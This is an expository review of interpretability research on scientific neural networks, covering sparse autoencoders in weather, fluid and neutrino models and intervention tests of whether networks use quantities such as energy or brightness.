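A linear probe needs a known target, so it cannot find unknown structure in a model. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They split a representation into thousands of candidate features, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. Teams have tried this on a fluid model, a weather model and a small simulator of flow past a cylinder, and reached quite different conclusions.

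### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the representations of the first. The aim is to separate the concepts that superposition mixes within single neurons. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the method to GraphCast, DeepMind's global weather model. GraphCast covers the Earth with 40,962 points and computes a list of 512 numbers, v, at each of them. The autoencoder rebuilds v in two steps:

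α = TopK(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec α + b

The encoder subtracts a constant offset b and uses the matrix W_enc to give each of 4,096 features a score. TopK then keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the activations α. Each feature also has a direction, a column of W_dec with length 1, and these directions together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each activation by its feature's direction and adds up the results.

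In an invented example, the representation is v = (1.2, 1.6, 3), the offset is zero and the dictionary has six directions. For simplicity, each direction's score is its dot product with v, whereas a real encoder learns its own weights.

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 |
| d₂ = (0, 1, 0) | 1.6 |
| d₃ = (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 |
| d₅ = (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.44 |
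| d₆ = (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.84 |

If only two features may be active, TopK keeps d₃ and d₄. The decoder then returns 3 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 3), which is v. Rebuilding v from the first three directions would require three active features.

Training adjusts the offset and both matrices to minimize the squared difference between v and v̂. This loss has no term for cyclones or any other physical concept. Researchers hope that a network with only 32 active features per point will reconstruct v best if each feature stands for something that recurs in the data. Some designs replace the fixed limit with a penalty on the sum of the activations.

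Features that never reach the top 32 get no correction from this loss, so they stay useless. MacMillan and Ouellette count a feature as dead if it has not been active on any of the last 5 million lists. To revive dead features, they add a second term to the loss that trains the 512 highest-scoring ones to reconstruct the error left by the active features. Even so, some of their sparsest dictionaries never had all their features in use.

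### Walrus and the shear flow

Polymathic AI pretrained Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, from astrophysics to classical fluids. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a dictionary on block 20 of the model's 40 blocks. Walrus divides the flow into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, and block 20 represents each patch with 2,816 numbers. The dictionary had eight times as many features, 22,528, with 32 active at once.

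They deliberately picked a simple flow that is part of Walrus's training data. In a shear flow, neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds, and the boundaries between them can roll up into vortices. To find the features that matter in such a flow, they used its enstrophy:

E = ∫ |ω|² dx

Here ω is the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. Enstrophy is high when a flow has strong vortices or sharp boundaries, and it falls as viscosity smooths them out.

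For one reference simulation, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald summed each feature's activation over the whole grid at every time step. They then calculated the rank correlation between this sum and enstrophy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two always rise and fall together. The best feature's correlation was 0.85. To test for chance correlations, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and used the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, 0.30, as the threshold.

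The best feature passes easily, but so do many others. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald give the share of features that pass as about 10% in their text and 6% in a figure caption, which would be roughly 2,250 or 1,350 features. They conclude that a correlation with enstrophy is not enough to identify the features that matter.

The threshold is probably also too low. Enstrophy changes smoothly during a simulation, and many activations probably do too. Two smooth series can easily correlate by accident, for instance because both decline. Shuffling destroys the smoothness, so it understates how often this happens. When the team ranked the features by the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best correlation was 0.50, just above the threshold of 0.48. Comparing the features with the enstrophy of an unrelated simulation would be a stricter test.

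Rosenfeld and Sonnewald next mapped where the top features were active. When they used features ranked across all the simulations, the maps for two simulations looked very similar at time step 15, although one fluid was five times as viscous as the other. One feature marked the bands of fluid moving one way, and another marked the bands between them. The similarity faded at later steps. Features switched to different patterns from one step to the next, and similarly shaped vortices did not activate the same features. A third simulation showed no clear patterns even early on.

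They suggest that Walrus may smooth the flow too much, leaving less structure to represent later, or that its representation may spread the structure over many weakly active features. The first explanation fits their set-up poorly. At every step they gave Walrus input from the numerical simulation rather than its own predictions, so any smoothing could not build up over time.

The maps may have matched early on simply because the flows were still alike. Both flows began as straight bands, and vortices had barely formed by step 15. The vortices later grew differently, so the maps had to differ too. However, a feature that represented the edge of a vortex should still have followed such edges wherever they appeared, and the team did not find one that did this consistently.

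A single step predicted by Walrus looks the same as the simulation, but its energy spectrum, which shows how much energy the flow has in structures of each size, differs systematically. For the reference simulation, the prediction had too little energy in structures that repeat about 8 to 15 times across the domain and too much in smaller ones. The errors differed with other settings. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald say in their abstract that they connect parts of these errors to particular features, but in the body of the paper they call the relationship unclear.

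### Storms and sea ice in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette are much more positive about GraphCast. They ran it on 40 years of weather data, collected 2.39 billion activation vectors from the eighth of its 16 layers, and found features for rainfall patterns, rainforests, desert heating and tropical cyclones. They identified some features by their daily or yearly cycles and others by comparing them with hand-labeled maps of extreme weather.

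The cyclone feature is the study's best case. A probe that used only this feature to classify points as inside or outside a cyclone reached an F1 score of 0.48 on data from 2019 to 2021, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. F1 combines the share of cyclone points that the probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

This gap exaggerates the dictionary's advantage. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so a probe that found every cyclone point but also flagged 1% of the other points would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct detection, giving an F1 of 0.02. A sparse feature is exactly zero at most points, which helps it avoid false alarms, while a neuron is nearly always nonzero. A linear probe on all 512 neurons together would be a fairer comparison, but MacMillan and Ouellette do not report one.

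Results for other kinds of weather were mixed. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single neuron scored 0.30, almost as high as the best features. No feature scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled pressure system diverts the weather around it. Some features marked the grid on which GraphCast computes, regardless of the weather.

Two features follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other data, but they say they have shown only a correlation. Polar temperatures also have a yearly cycle, so a feature for cold polar air could show much the same pattern.

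The control was another dictionary, trained on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data contain them, so a yearly cycle is not evidence that GraphCast learned anything. The random copy's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained model's features looked more like weather, but this comparison was made only by eye. A cyclone score for the random copy would have been more informative.

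They also changed the cyclone feature during a forecast of Hurricane Ida. At each step they multiplied its activation by 1 + γ, left unchanged the part of the representation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, and let GraphCast continue. Over ten days, positive values of γ strengthened the storm and negative values weakened it. With γ = 0.5 the storm grew uncontrollably, but with smaller changes it kept roughly the same path and still weakened over land.

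The changed storms also obeyed the balance of forces that holds around a real one:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

In this equation, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the wind around the eye, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a factor for the Earth's rotation. For moderate values of γ, the wind speed that MacMillan and Ouellette calculated from the pressure matched the wind speed in the forecast, so the change affected wind and pressure together, as the equation requires.

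This is considerably better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature affects the forecast. It does not show that the feature itself contains the balance of forces, because eight more layers process the changed numbers and, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, may correct an unphysical change. Changing a random direction by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to the cyclone feature.

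### Shifting the timing of a simulated wake

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, used sparse autoencoder features to correct a model rather than explain it. Their model is a surrogate, a fast learned substitute for a fluid simulator, that predicts how vortices detach behind a cylinder. Such models often produce the right vortices at slightly wrong times. The team tried to shift the vortices' timing by eight frames, about a third of a cycle, without retraining the surrogate.

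They trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on its 128-number representation and looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. If the two activations are A cos θ and A sin θ, a rotation by an angle φ turns the first into

A cos θ cos φ − A sin θ sin φ = A cos(θ + φ)

and the second into A sin(θ + φ). The oscillation keeps its strength A and only its timing changes. Hu and colleagues let φ vary slowly over time and fitted it to the target.

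| Method | Share of the squared error removed |
|---|---|
| Rotating sparse features | 26.1% |
| Rotating principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating raw neurons | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to sparse features | 0.0% |
| Multiplying sparse features by a constant | −118.6% |
| Fixing sparse features at a constant value | −494.1% |

Principal components are the directions along which the representation varies most. The last two methods, both common ways of steering language models, made the prediction much worse because they disturbed the oscillation instead of shifting it.

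Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the settings and measured the results on the same simulation. This probably did not determine the ranking, since even the worst setting with sparse features removed 21.3%. But the correction was small, reducing the error from about 115% to about 99% of the typical size of the target signal.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from learning the features. A dictionary of 1,024 features has 523,776 possible pairs, compared with 8,128 for 128 neurons or principal components, so a good pair is easier to find. Repeating the experiment with 1,024 random directions would help settle this.

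### Why the verdicts differ

| | Walrus | GraphCast | Cylinder surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per location | 2,816 | 512 | 128 |
| Features in the dictionary | 22,528 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| How the team chose features | Correlation with total enstrophy | Cycles in time and maps of labelled weather | Frequency and timing of oscillations |
| Did the team change features and watch the output? | No | Yes | Yes |

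The choice of target probably accounts for much of the difference. Total enstrophy is a single number at each time step, so any feature with a similar trend will match it. To match a cyclone map, a feature must be active in the right places among thousands of locations at each time step. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also had enstrophy maps, but they compared them with the features by eye. Scoring each feature against local enstrophy would have made the two studies easier to compare.

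A cyclone is also easier to find than the vortices in a shear flow, because it is compact, lasts for days and looks broadly similar in every ocean. Vortices in a shear flow stretch and merge, and physicists have no single agreed way to divide such a flow into parts. The cylinder wake is easier still, because it repeats the same motion.

The larger Walrus dictionary may also have had too little data. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained it on 112 simulations, or about 23 million patches if they used each of the 200 time steps once. MacMillan and Ouellette needed at least 20 years of weather data, more than a billion vectors, before their training error levelled off, though the two models are too different for a direct comparison.

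Finally, the teams asked different questions. MacMillan and Ouellette looked for clear examples and found several among 4,096 features, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for features that keep the same role over time and across simulations. Both results are consistent with a model in which only a few features have a clear physical meaning.

### Features that change with the random seed

A dictionary starts from random directions, and different starting points can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed. The two dictionaries shared only 30% of their features for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a much smaller model. Dictionaries with a TopK limit, the kind used for Walrus and GraphCast, were less stable than those with a penalty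 on the activations.

The six-direction dictionary shows how this can happen. If d₃ and d₄ always occur together, training could replace them with (d₃ + d₄)/√2 and (d₃ − d₄)/√2. The new directions differ from the old ones but span the same plane, so they rebuild v just as well, with activations of 3.54 and 0.71.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in the language model GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries with different seeds, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. This is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was less strict. The features that rarely reappeared still lay in much the same region of the representation from one dictionary to the next. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's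 predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built new dictionaries from the features that appeared most reliably across seeds, with almost no loss of accuracy. This method suits physicists who want a stable list of features, but it does not identify which directions within an unstable region have a physical meaning. Latents in general have the same identifiability problem.

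In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five dictionaries on each of GraphCast's 16 layers. In the eighth layer, every dictionary had a cyclone feature, but the feature differed between dictionaries. Its typical F1 score for the storm's position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. A claim about GraphCast's cyclone feature therefore depends partly on the seed used to train the dictionary.

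They argue that the overall organisation is more stable. In each dictionary, several features carry information about a storm's position, and some of these also follow its pressure pattern. This description is loose enough to cover quite different arrangements. Among the four leading features, the effective number that carried both kinds of information varied from 1.39 to 2.88.

Across all five seeds, the leading cyclone feature matched the storm's current position best in the early layers, but from the eighth layer on it better matched the position six hours later, the time GraphCast is predicting. Liu and colleagues point out that this correlation, like the others, does not show that the forecast depends on those features.

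Rosenfeld and Sonnewald base their main analysis on a single Walrus dictionary so, as they acknowledge, some of the disorder they found may come from that dictionary rather than from Walrus. Training more dictionaries with a few different seeds would test this and take little compute.

### Known concepts and ordinary probes

If researchers already know which concept they want, an ordinary probe is often the better tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding probes on sparse features to five standard methods improved results on 113 classification tasks with language models. With plenty of data, the sparse probes looked like the best choice for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered overall accuracy on new examples. They brought no consistent gain when data were scarce or mislabelled, and they often did worse on examples that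 differed from the training data.

The usual reply is the title of a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). This advice suits physicists looking for new structure. It also means that finding cyclones, which have had labels for decades, is mainly a test of the method. The sea-ice features come closer to a discovery, because GraphCast received no data on ice extent, but they are harder to confirm.

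The cylinder experiment goes against this advice, since it uses sparse features to act on a known oscillation and they work better than the two alternatives. But neither alternative was a probe, meaning a direction fitted directly to that oscillation, so the experiment does not show whether a probe would work as well.

### Chance matches among thousands of features

A large dictionary will produce some matches by chance, as will a search over many candidate particle masses. If each of Walrus's 22,528 features had a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking like a vortex on a given map, about 23 would do so. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald warn that having so many features invites confirmation bias.

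Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested partly random dictionaries, including a version in which every direction had to stay close to its random starting point. On language models, these dictionaries scored 0.87 for how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. When the team changed features to edit the model's answers, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

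These directions were only partly random, though, because training could move each one as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction within that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful one, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in one of the models, have a cosine near zero. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the dictionaries were clearly worse at rebuilding the representation and at editing answers, but still as good at classifying text with a single feature. The team attributes the classification result to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will fit a concept by chance.

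In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial representations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four dictionary designs accounted for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them common. This is somewhat reassuring about the Walrus and GraphCast dictionaries, which use TopK. But physicists searching for new phenomena are usually interested in rare features, and a dictionary can rebuild most of the representation without finding them.

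Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of the method itself. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used a better evaluation in their neutrino study, where they required features to pass tests on held-out data and comparisons with matched nuisance quantities, and to replicate in separately trained dictionaries.

### Dictionaries built for fields

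Standard dictionaries were developed for work on language, and their design may cause some of their problems in physics. A standard feature has one activation for each vector, which measures how strongly a concept is present but not how it extends over space. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) proposes an alternative based on neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another and can work at different grid resolutions.

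In this design, each feature has a map of activations across the domain. The design limits how many features are active and how much of its map each feature may use. The decoder slides each feature's pattern across the domain, multiplies it by the activation at each place, and adds up the results. If a pattern moves, the same feature can stay active while its map shifts.

Tolooshams and colleagues tested this with a handwritten digit that moved across an image. A standard dictionary kept switching features as the digit moved, while the new one used the same features throughout. The new dictionary also worked on finer grids than those in its training data. However, it needs more computing power, and it assumes that neighbouring points are related, so scrambling the pixels removes its advantage.

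The moving digit resembles the vortices in Walrus, which features did not follow reliably, but the digit test overstates how much the new design would help with them. The standard dictionary in that test had to encode the whole image at once, while the dictionaries for Walrus and GraphCast encode each location separately, so a feature can already move from one location to the next. The new design could still help with a vortex that covers several patches, because a single feature could describe its whole shape.

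Tolooshams and colleagues have so far trained these dictionaries on images and synthetic data, not on the internal representation of a physics model. A natural test would be to train dictionaries on block 20 of Walrus with several random seeds and measure how well their features track vortices after time step 15.

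## Intervention experiments: whether a model uses the physics it represents

Most findings from probes and dictionaries concern what a representation contains. In the hurricane experiment on GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette also tested whether the model uses a feature, by changing it and finding that the forecast changed too. Many decodable quantities might fail such a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives two reasons. A probe may pick up something that only accompanies the quantity, and later layers may never use what the probe finds.

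Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this gap in a language model. They took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and decomposed its direction into sparse features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily those whose removal changed the model's behaviour, so the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify which features the model used.

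### Swapping the energy of two states

Liao and Cao test whether a network uses a conserved quantity, such as energy, by swapping its value between two states. Their method in *The Objective Decides*, activation interchange, has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the energy φ(s) of a state s from the representation h(s). Let û be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1.
2. Pick another state s′, the donor, and overwrite the part of h(s) that lies along û with the donor's: h_new = h(s) + û (û·h(s′) − û·h(s)).
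3. Run the rest of the network for one time step and record the change in a chosen output.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of states, and correlate the change in the output with the difference in energy, φ(s′) − φ(s).

This correlation, τ, is near 1 if the output follows the donor's energy and near 0 if it does not. For example, if û is (0.6, 0.8), the state's representation is (1, 3) and the donor's is (5, 5), their parts along û are 3 and 7. The new representation is then (1, 3) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 6.2). Its part along û is now 7, and its part at right angles to û is unchanged.

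A pendulum's energy depends only on its angle and its angular velocity. The edited representation therefore describes an impossible pendulum, with the angle and velocity of one state and the energy of another. The experiment shows whether the network's prediction follows the angle and velocity or the energy.

Liao and Cao trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but τ was −0.01. They then trained a separate head on the same frozen representation to output the largest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends only on the energy. For this head, τ was +0.97. They conclude that the network represents energy but does not use it to predict the next state. This is plausible, since the angle and velocity already determine the next state.

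They found the same pattern in several other systems:

| System and quantity | R² of the probe | τ for the next state | τ for a head trained on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Body attracted to a fixed centre, angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Two bodies under gravity, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
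| Wave, energy | 0.13 or 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

The two values of R² for the wave come from different networks. A probe on the network that predicts the wave's next state recovered the energy with an R² of 0.13. The 0.99 comes from a second network, which Liao and Cao trained on an energy-related target. Their summary lists 0.99 beside the next-state result of 0.00, as if one network had produced both. The next-state network hardly represents energy in a linearly readable form, so the wave is not an example of a network that represents energy in that form but does not use it.

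### Must a head trained on energy use it?

A head that has to output energy can hardly do so without using it, so one might object that the high values of τ are trivial. For a linear head the objection is correct. Suppose the head computes w·h + b and gives the energy accurately. The head is then an energy probe itself, and û is w divided by its length. Interchange changes its output by

w·û (û·h(s′) − û·h(s)) = w·h(s′) − w·h(s)

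which is just the difference between the energies that the head assigns to the two states. A τ near 1 follows from the head's accuracy. A nonlinear head could in principle get the energy from other directions, but it still has to get it from somewhere.

Liao and Cao answer that the change from −0.01 to +0.97 must come from the objective, because the representation and the probe are identical in both tests. This holds only for the head's objective, since they froze the backbone. For the pendulum, the comparison therefore shows only that two components that use the same representation can depend on different parts of it.

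The energy heads are a more useful check on the method because we know they use energy. Interchange misses much of that use, giving only +0.31 for the circuit and +0.39 for the two bodies under gravity. In a series of pendulum networks, τ for the energy head peaked at +0.70 with 16 hidden units and fell to +0.19 with 64. The larger networks store energy along several directions, so overwriting one leaves the others in place. A more conservative estimate for the pendulum also lowers the energy head's result from +0.97 to +0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.28.

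Liao and Cao therefore treat their positive values as lower bounds. The values near zero may also be too low, since a network could use energy through a direction that they did not overwrite. This is less likely for the pendulum, where they overwrote up to 16 directions at once and found no more effect than with random ones.

The zeros could also arise because changes of opposite sign cancel. For next-state prediction, the chosen output is one coordinate of the predicted state. If a network does use energy to set the pendulum's speed, a donor with four times the kinetic energy at the bottom of the swing will double the predicted speed, say from 2 to 4. The velocity then changes by +2 if the pendulum is moving right and by −2 if it is moving left. Over many pairs these changes cancel, so τ is zero although every prediction has changed. The comparison with random directions relies on a signed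 slope, which cancels in the same way. Measuring the energy of the predicted state would avoid the problem, because the energy rises in both cases.

### The rule for when an invariant matters

Liao and Cao's rule for next-state prediction is that the effect of overwriting an invariant depends on its algebraic relation to the output. If the invariant is roughly a weighted sum of the output coordinates, overwriting it changes the output. If it is a nonlinear function of them with no linear part, as energy is for the pendulum, τ stays near zero.

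Total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities that a network predicts, and overwriting it strongly changed the predictions. The researchers classify this as a confound, because it follows from the algebra whether or not the network needs momentum. They then trained a head to output asinh(P), which always increases with the momentum P, and found a τ of +0.60. This changed the task from predicting how each body moves to reporting the momentum, as well as changing the algebra of the output, which they consider the only change. The objection about energy heads therefore applies here too.

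One of the momentum figures also looks wrong. The paper gives a τ of −1.02 for two bodies joined by a spring, but a correlation cannot be lower than −1. Elsewhere, it gives −0.69 for the spring.

Liao and Cao write that the next-state result measures how much an invariant "leaks into the output coordinates", not whether it is useful. Their experiments support this more modest conclusion better than their headline claim that the networks do not use energy.

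### Poseidon-B and the link to failures on new data

Liao and Cao tested another group's pretrained fluid model, the 158-million-parameter Poseidon-B, on 512 simulated flows. At the model's narrowest layer, a probe recovered the kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but overwriting it had almost no correlated effect on the predicted flow. In a layer close to the output, overwriting the flow's total horizontal velocity gave a τ of +0.36, while overwriting the kinetic energy still gave only −0.04. This fits the rule, because the total horizontal velocity is a sum of numbers that the model predicts.

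However, Poseidon-B is a U-Net, a design in which shortcuts carry information from early layers directly to late ones. Editing the narrowest layer doesn't change the information in the shortcuts, so the prediction could stay the same even if the model normally used what the team overwrote.

The best argument for measuring use comes from Liao and Cao's experiment on twelve smaller models. The task included a misleading shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in training but not elsewhere. A probe recovered the relevant invariant from all twelve models with an R² of 1.00, but in an out-of-distribution test six scored 1.00 and the other six about 0.14. For each model, Liao and Cao subtracted the τ for its own prediction from the τ for a head trained on the invariant. This gap was about +0.66 in the models that generalised and −0.13 in those that failed, and it correlated with accuracy (r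 = +0.97).

The models form two tight groups, and any measure that separates two such groups will have a correlation close to 1, so the correlation does not show that the measure can predict small differences in accuracy. The result is still useful because the probe could not tell the groups apart. It would be more convincing with models that fail by different amounts, and on a real physics task, which Liao and Cao name as the next step. A developer who has suitable test data can also find the failures directly.

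Interventions do have an effect when the output has to show the decoded quantity. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, rendered 200 videos for each of three simple scenes and fitted probes to three video-generation models. By adding the probe's vector for a ball's rolling direction to the activations, they could change which way the ball rolled. Gravity was also decodable, with an R² at least 0.40 higher than that of a probe on the model's input, so the models had computed it from the motion. But the steering result covers only rolling direction, so it remains open whether the models use their estimate of gravity to generate a falling ball.

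### One neutrino model with two heads

IceCube is a neutrino telescope made of light sensors in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. Astronomers need the direction of each neutrino to trace it to its source. *IceCube -- Neutrinos in Deep Ice* (2023) describes the best entries in a public competition to reconstruct these directions. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used the competition's simulated events to study PolarBERT.

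PolarBERT turns up to 127 light pulses into a summary of 256 numbers. Its developers pretrained it to predict hidden sensors and the total charge, a measure of how much light the sensors recorded. They then fine-tuned it to predict the neutrino's direction. The direction head receives only the summary, so, unlike in Poseidon-B, information cannot bypass an edit to the summary.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on these summaries. They divided a million events into five separate sets: 75% to train the autoencoder, 10% to check how well it rebuilds the summaries, 7% to find promising features, 6% to validate them and 2% for interventions. This meant that no feature was validated on the events used to find it. They chose the number of features and the sparsity before looking at any physical labels.

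The main finding was a bright-clean feature, which separates bright, clean events from dim ones dominated by auxiliary pulses. Auxiliary pulses are those the detector did not fully digitise, and they are more often noise. An event is clean if they make up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its charge. If one event is drawn at random from each group, the feature has a 91% chance of being more active in the bright, clean one, compared with 50% for guessing.

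Bright events differ from dim ones in other ways, such as the number of pulses. The team therefore compared events with similar pulse counts, total charge and true directions, and the score fell from 0.91 to 0.79. Part of the original score evidently came from differences in these quantities. The team also added artificial auxiliary pulses to events and reran the model on them, and the feature's activity dropped as expected.

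A similar feature appeared in all four dictionaries trained from different random seeds, and it passed every matched comparison in three of them. A feature for auxiliary pulses was less stable and passed in only one.

The team then tested whether the direction head uses these features. To remove a feature, they set it to zero, rebuilt the summary and passed it to the head. To write one, they gave it a value from another kind of event, for example by putting the value from a clean event into an event full of auxiliary pulses. They compared each edit with edits to unrelated features that are active about equally often.

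Removing the bright-clean feature raised the direction error by 0.03 degrees, compared with 0.02 for unrelated features. Writing the feature in had no more effect than in the controls. Because several features might share the information, the team also removed all 194 features whose activity falls as auxiliary pulses increase. This had no effect in three of the four dictionaries. In the fourth, the error changed by about 10 degrees because the group included a feature that the dictionary cannot rebuild the summary without.

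For scale, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Rebuilding the summary from the dictionary without edits changed it by only 0.65 degrees, so a poor dictionary does not explain the missing effect.

The 0.03 degrees is a change in average error, whereas the 56 degrees is how far the prediction moved. A prediction can move without getting much worse. If it is 50 degrees off and moves 3 degrees in a random direction, its expected error rises by only about 0.03 degrees. Removing the feature might therefore have moved individual predictions by a few degrees, which is still small compared with 56 but much more than 0.03.

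### Directions that matter but have no name

One feature had a large effect on the direction head without representing a clear concept. Its average activity rises with total charge, but in single events it is almost unrelated to charge. Setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0 degrees in bright, clean events and by 10.9 degrees in dim, clean ones. The error grew whether the team raised or lowered the feature, although opposite effects would be expected if the head used it as a measure of brightness. The team concludes that the feature keeps the summary in the range that the head can handle.

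Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also looked for the direction the head is most sensitive to without the dictionary. For each event they computed J, the matrix of slopes that shows how the predicted direction responds to a small change in each of the 256 numbers. They averaged JᵀJ over thousands of events and found the direction in those 256 numbers with the greatest effect on the prediction. It accounts for 98% of the total sensitivity, and a separate set of events gave a direction only 5.6 degrees away.

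This direction matches none of the physical quantities the team tested. Its cosine similarity with every validated feature was below 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The team also trained dictionaries specifically to preserve the head's output. These contained between 6 and 16 features that affected the head, but none of those features passed validation for any concept.

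The 98% is an average that gives most weight to the events in which the head is most sensitive. For example, if nine events have a sensitivity of 0.1 and one has a sensitivity of 10, the squared sensitivities total 100.09, of which the single event contributes 100. In PolarBERT, the direction explains none of the sensitivity of the median event. The head also can't rely on this direction alone, because a single number can't specify a point on the sky. The result is therefore not evidence of one hidden physical variable behind all the predictions.

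### The same features under an uncertainty head

Someone judging how far to trust a predicted direction needs to know whether the event is clean, but that information has little obvious use in predicting the direction itself. The team trained a second head on the same frozen summary to predict the size of the direction error, and repeated the removals.

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in the logarithm of predicted error |
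|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Auxiliary feature | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 194 features that fall with auxiliary pulses | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features that rise with auxiliary pulses | −0.01° | −0.085 |

The second head predicts the logarithm of one plus the error in degrees. An increase of 0.31 therefore multiplies one plus the error by about 1.36, so a predicted error of 9 degrees becomes 12.6. An increase makes sense because the head should predict a larger error without the sign that an event is bright and clean. The effect appeared in all four dictionaries, ranging from +0.19 to +0.61. The auxiliary feature alone had a clear effect in only one of them.

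This is better evidence than the result for the pendulum's energy head, because Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did not train the uncertainty head to report brightness or cleanliness, so its dependence on them was not built into the task. Physicists would still expect this dependence, since bright, clean events are easier to reconstruct, and the team describes the result as a positive control. Saying that "the model uses brightness" is incomplete, because only one of the two heads uses it, although both receive the same 256 numbers.

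The uncertainty head is better than charge at selecting events with small direction errors. The median error over all events is 51.3 degrees. It falls to 20.2 degrees for the 20% of events with the most charge, and to 3.2 degrees for the 20% with the smallest predicted error. When half the events are kept, the median error is 37.7 degrees if they are selected by charge and 11.2 degrees if they are selected by predicted error.

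The sparse features contribute little to this gain directly. A linear formula fitted to the same summary did just as well, and the bright-clean feature is a poor way to select events by itself because it is active in only about 14% of them. The dictionary instead helped explain what the selection depends on. Charge alone is also a rather weak baseline. A fairer comparison would have selected events with a classifier that combined five simple quantities, including charge and the number of pulses. That classifier scored 0.787 at separating events with large errors from events with small ones, compared with 0.925 for the uncertainty head.

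Fine-tuning PolarBERT to predict direction lowered the R² of a linear probe for total charge from 0.997 to 0.960, so the share of the variation that the probe misses grew from 0.3% to 4%. The high starting value is expected because total charge was one of the pretraining targets. The drop is much smaller than the damage reported in the orbit experiments, but it could matter to anyone who later adds a head that needs the charge. The team suggests tracking such quantities during fine-tuning, but nobody has tried this on PolarBERT yet.

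All of these results come from simulated events. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues point out that the dictionary needs no true labels, so physicists could train one on real IceCube data. The uncertainty head is harder to transfer because it is trained on the true direction error, which only the simulation provides. If real ice scatters light differently from the simulated ice, the head might still depend on the bright-clean feature but rank the events wrongly.

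### What an intervention can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models by the evidence they need. A probe supports a claim about association, for example that a feature is more active in clean events. An intervention supports a claim about an average effect, for example that removing the feature raises the predicted error in the events tested. A claim about what would have happened in a particular case needs more than either. They examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

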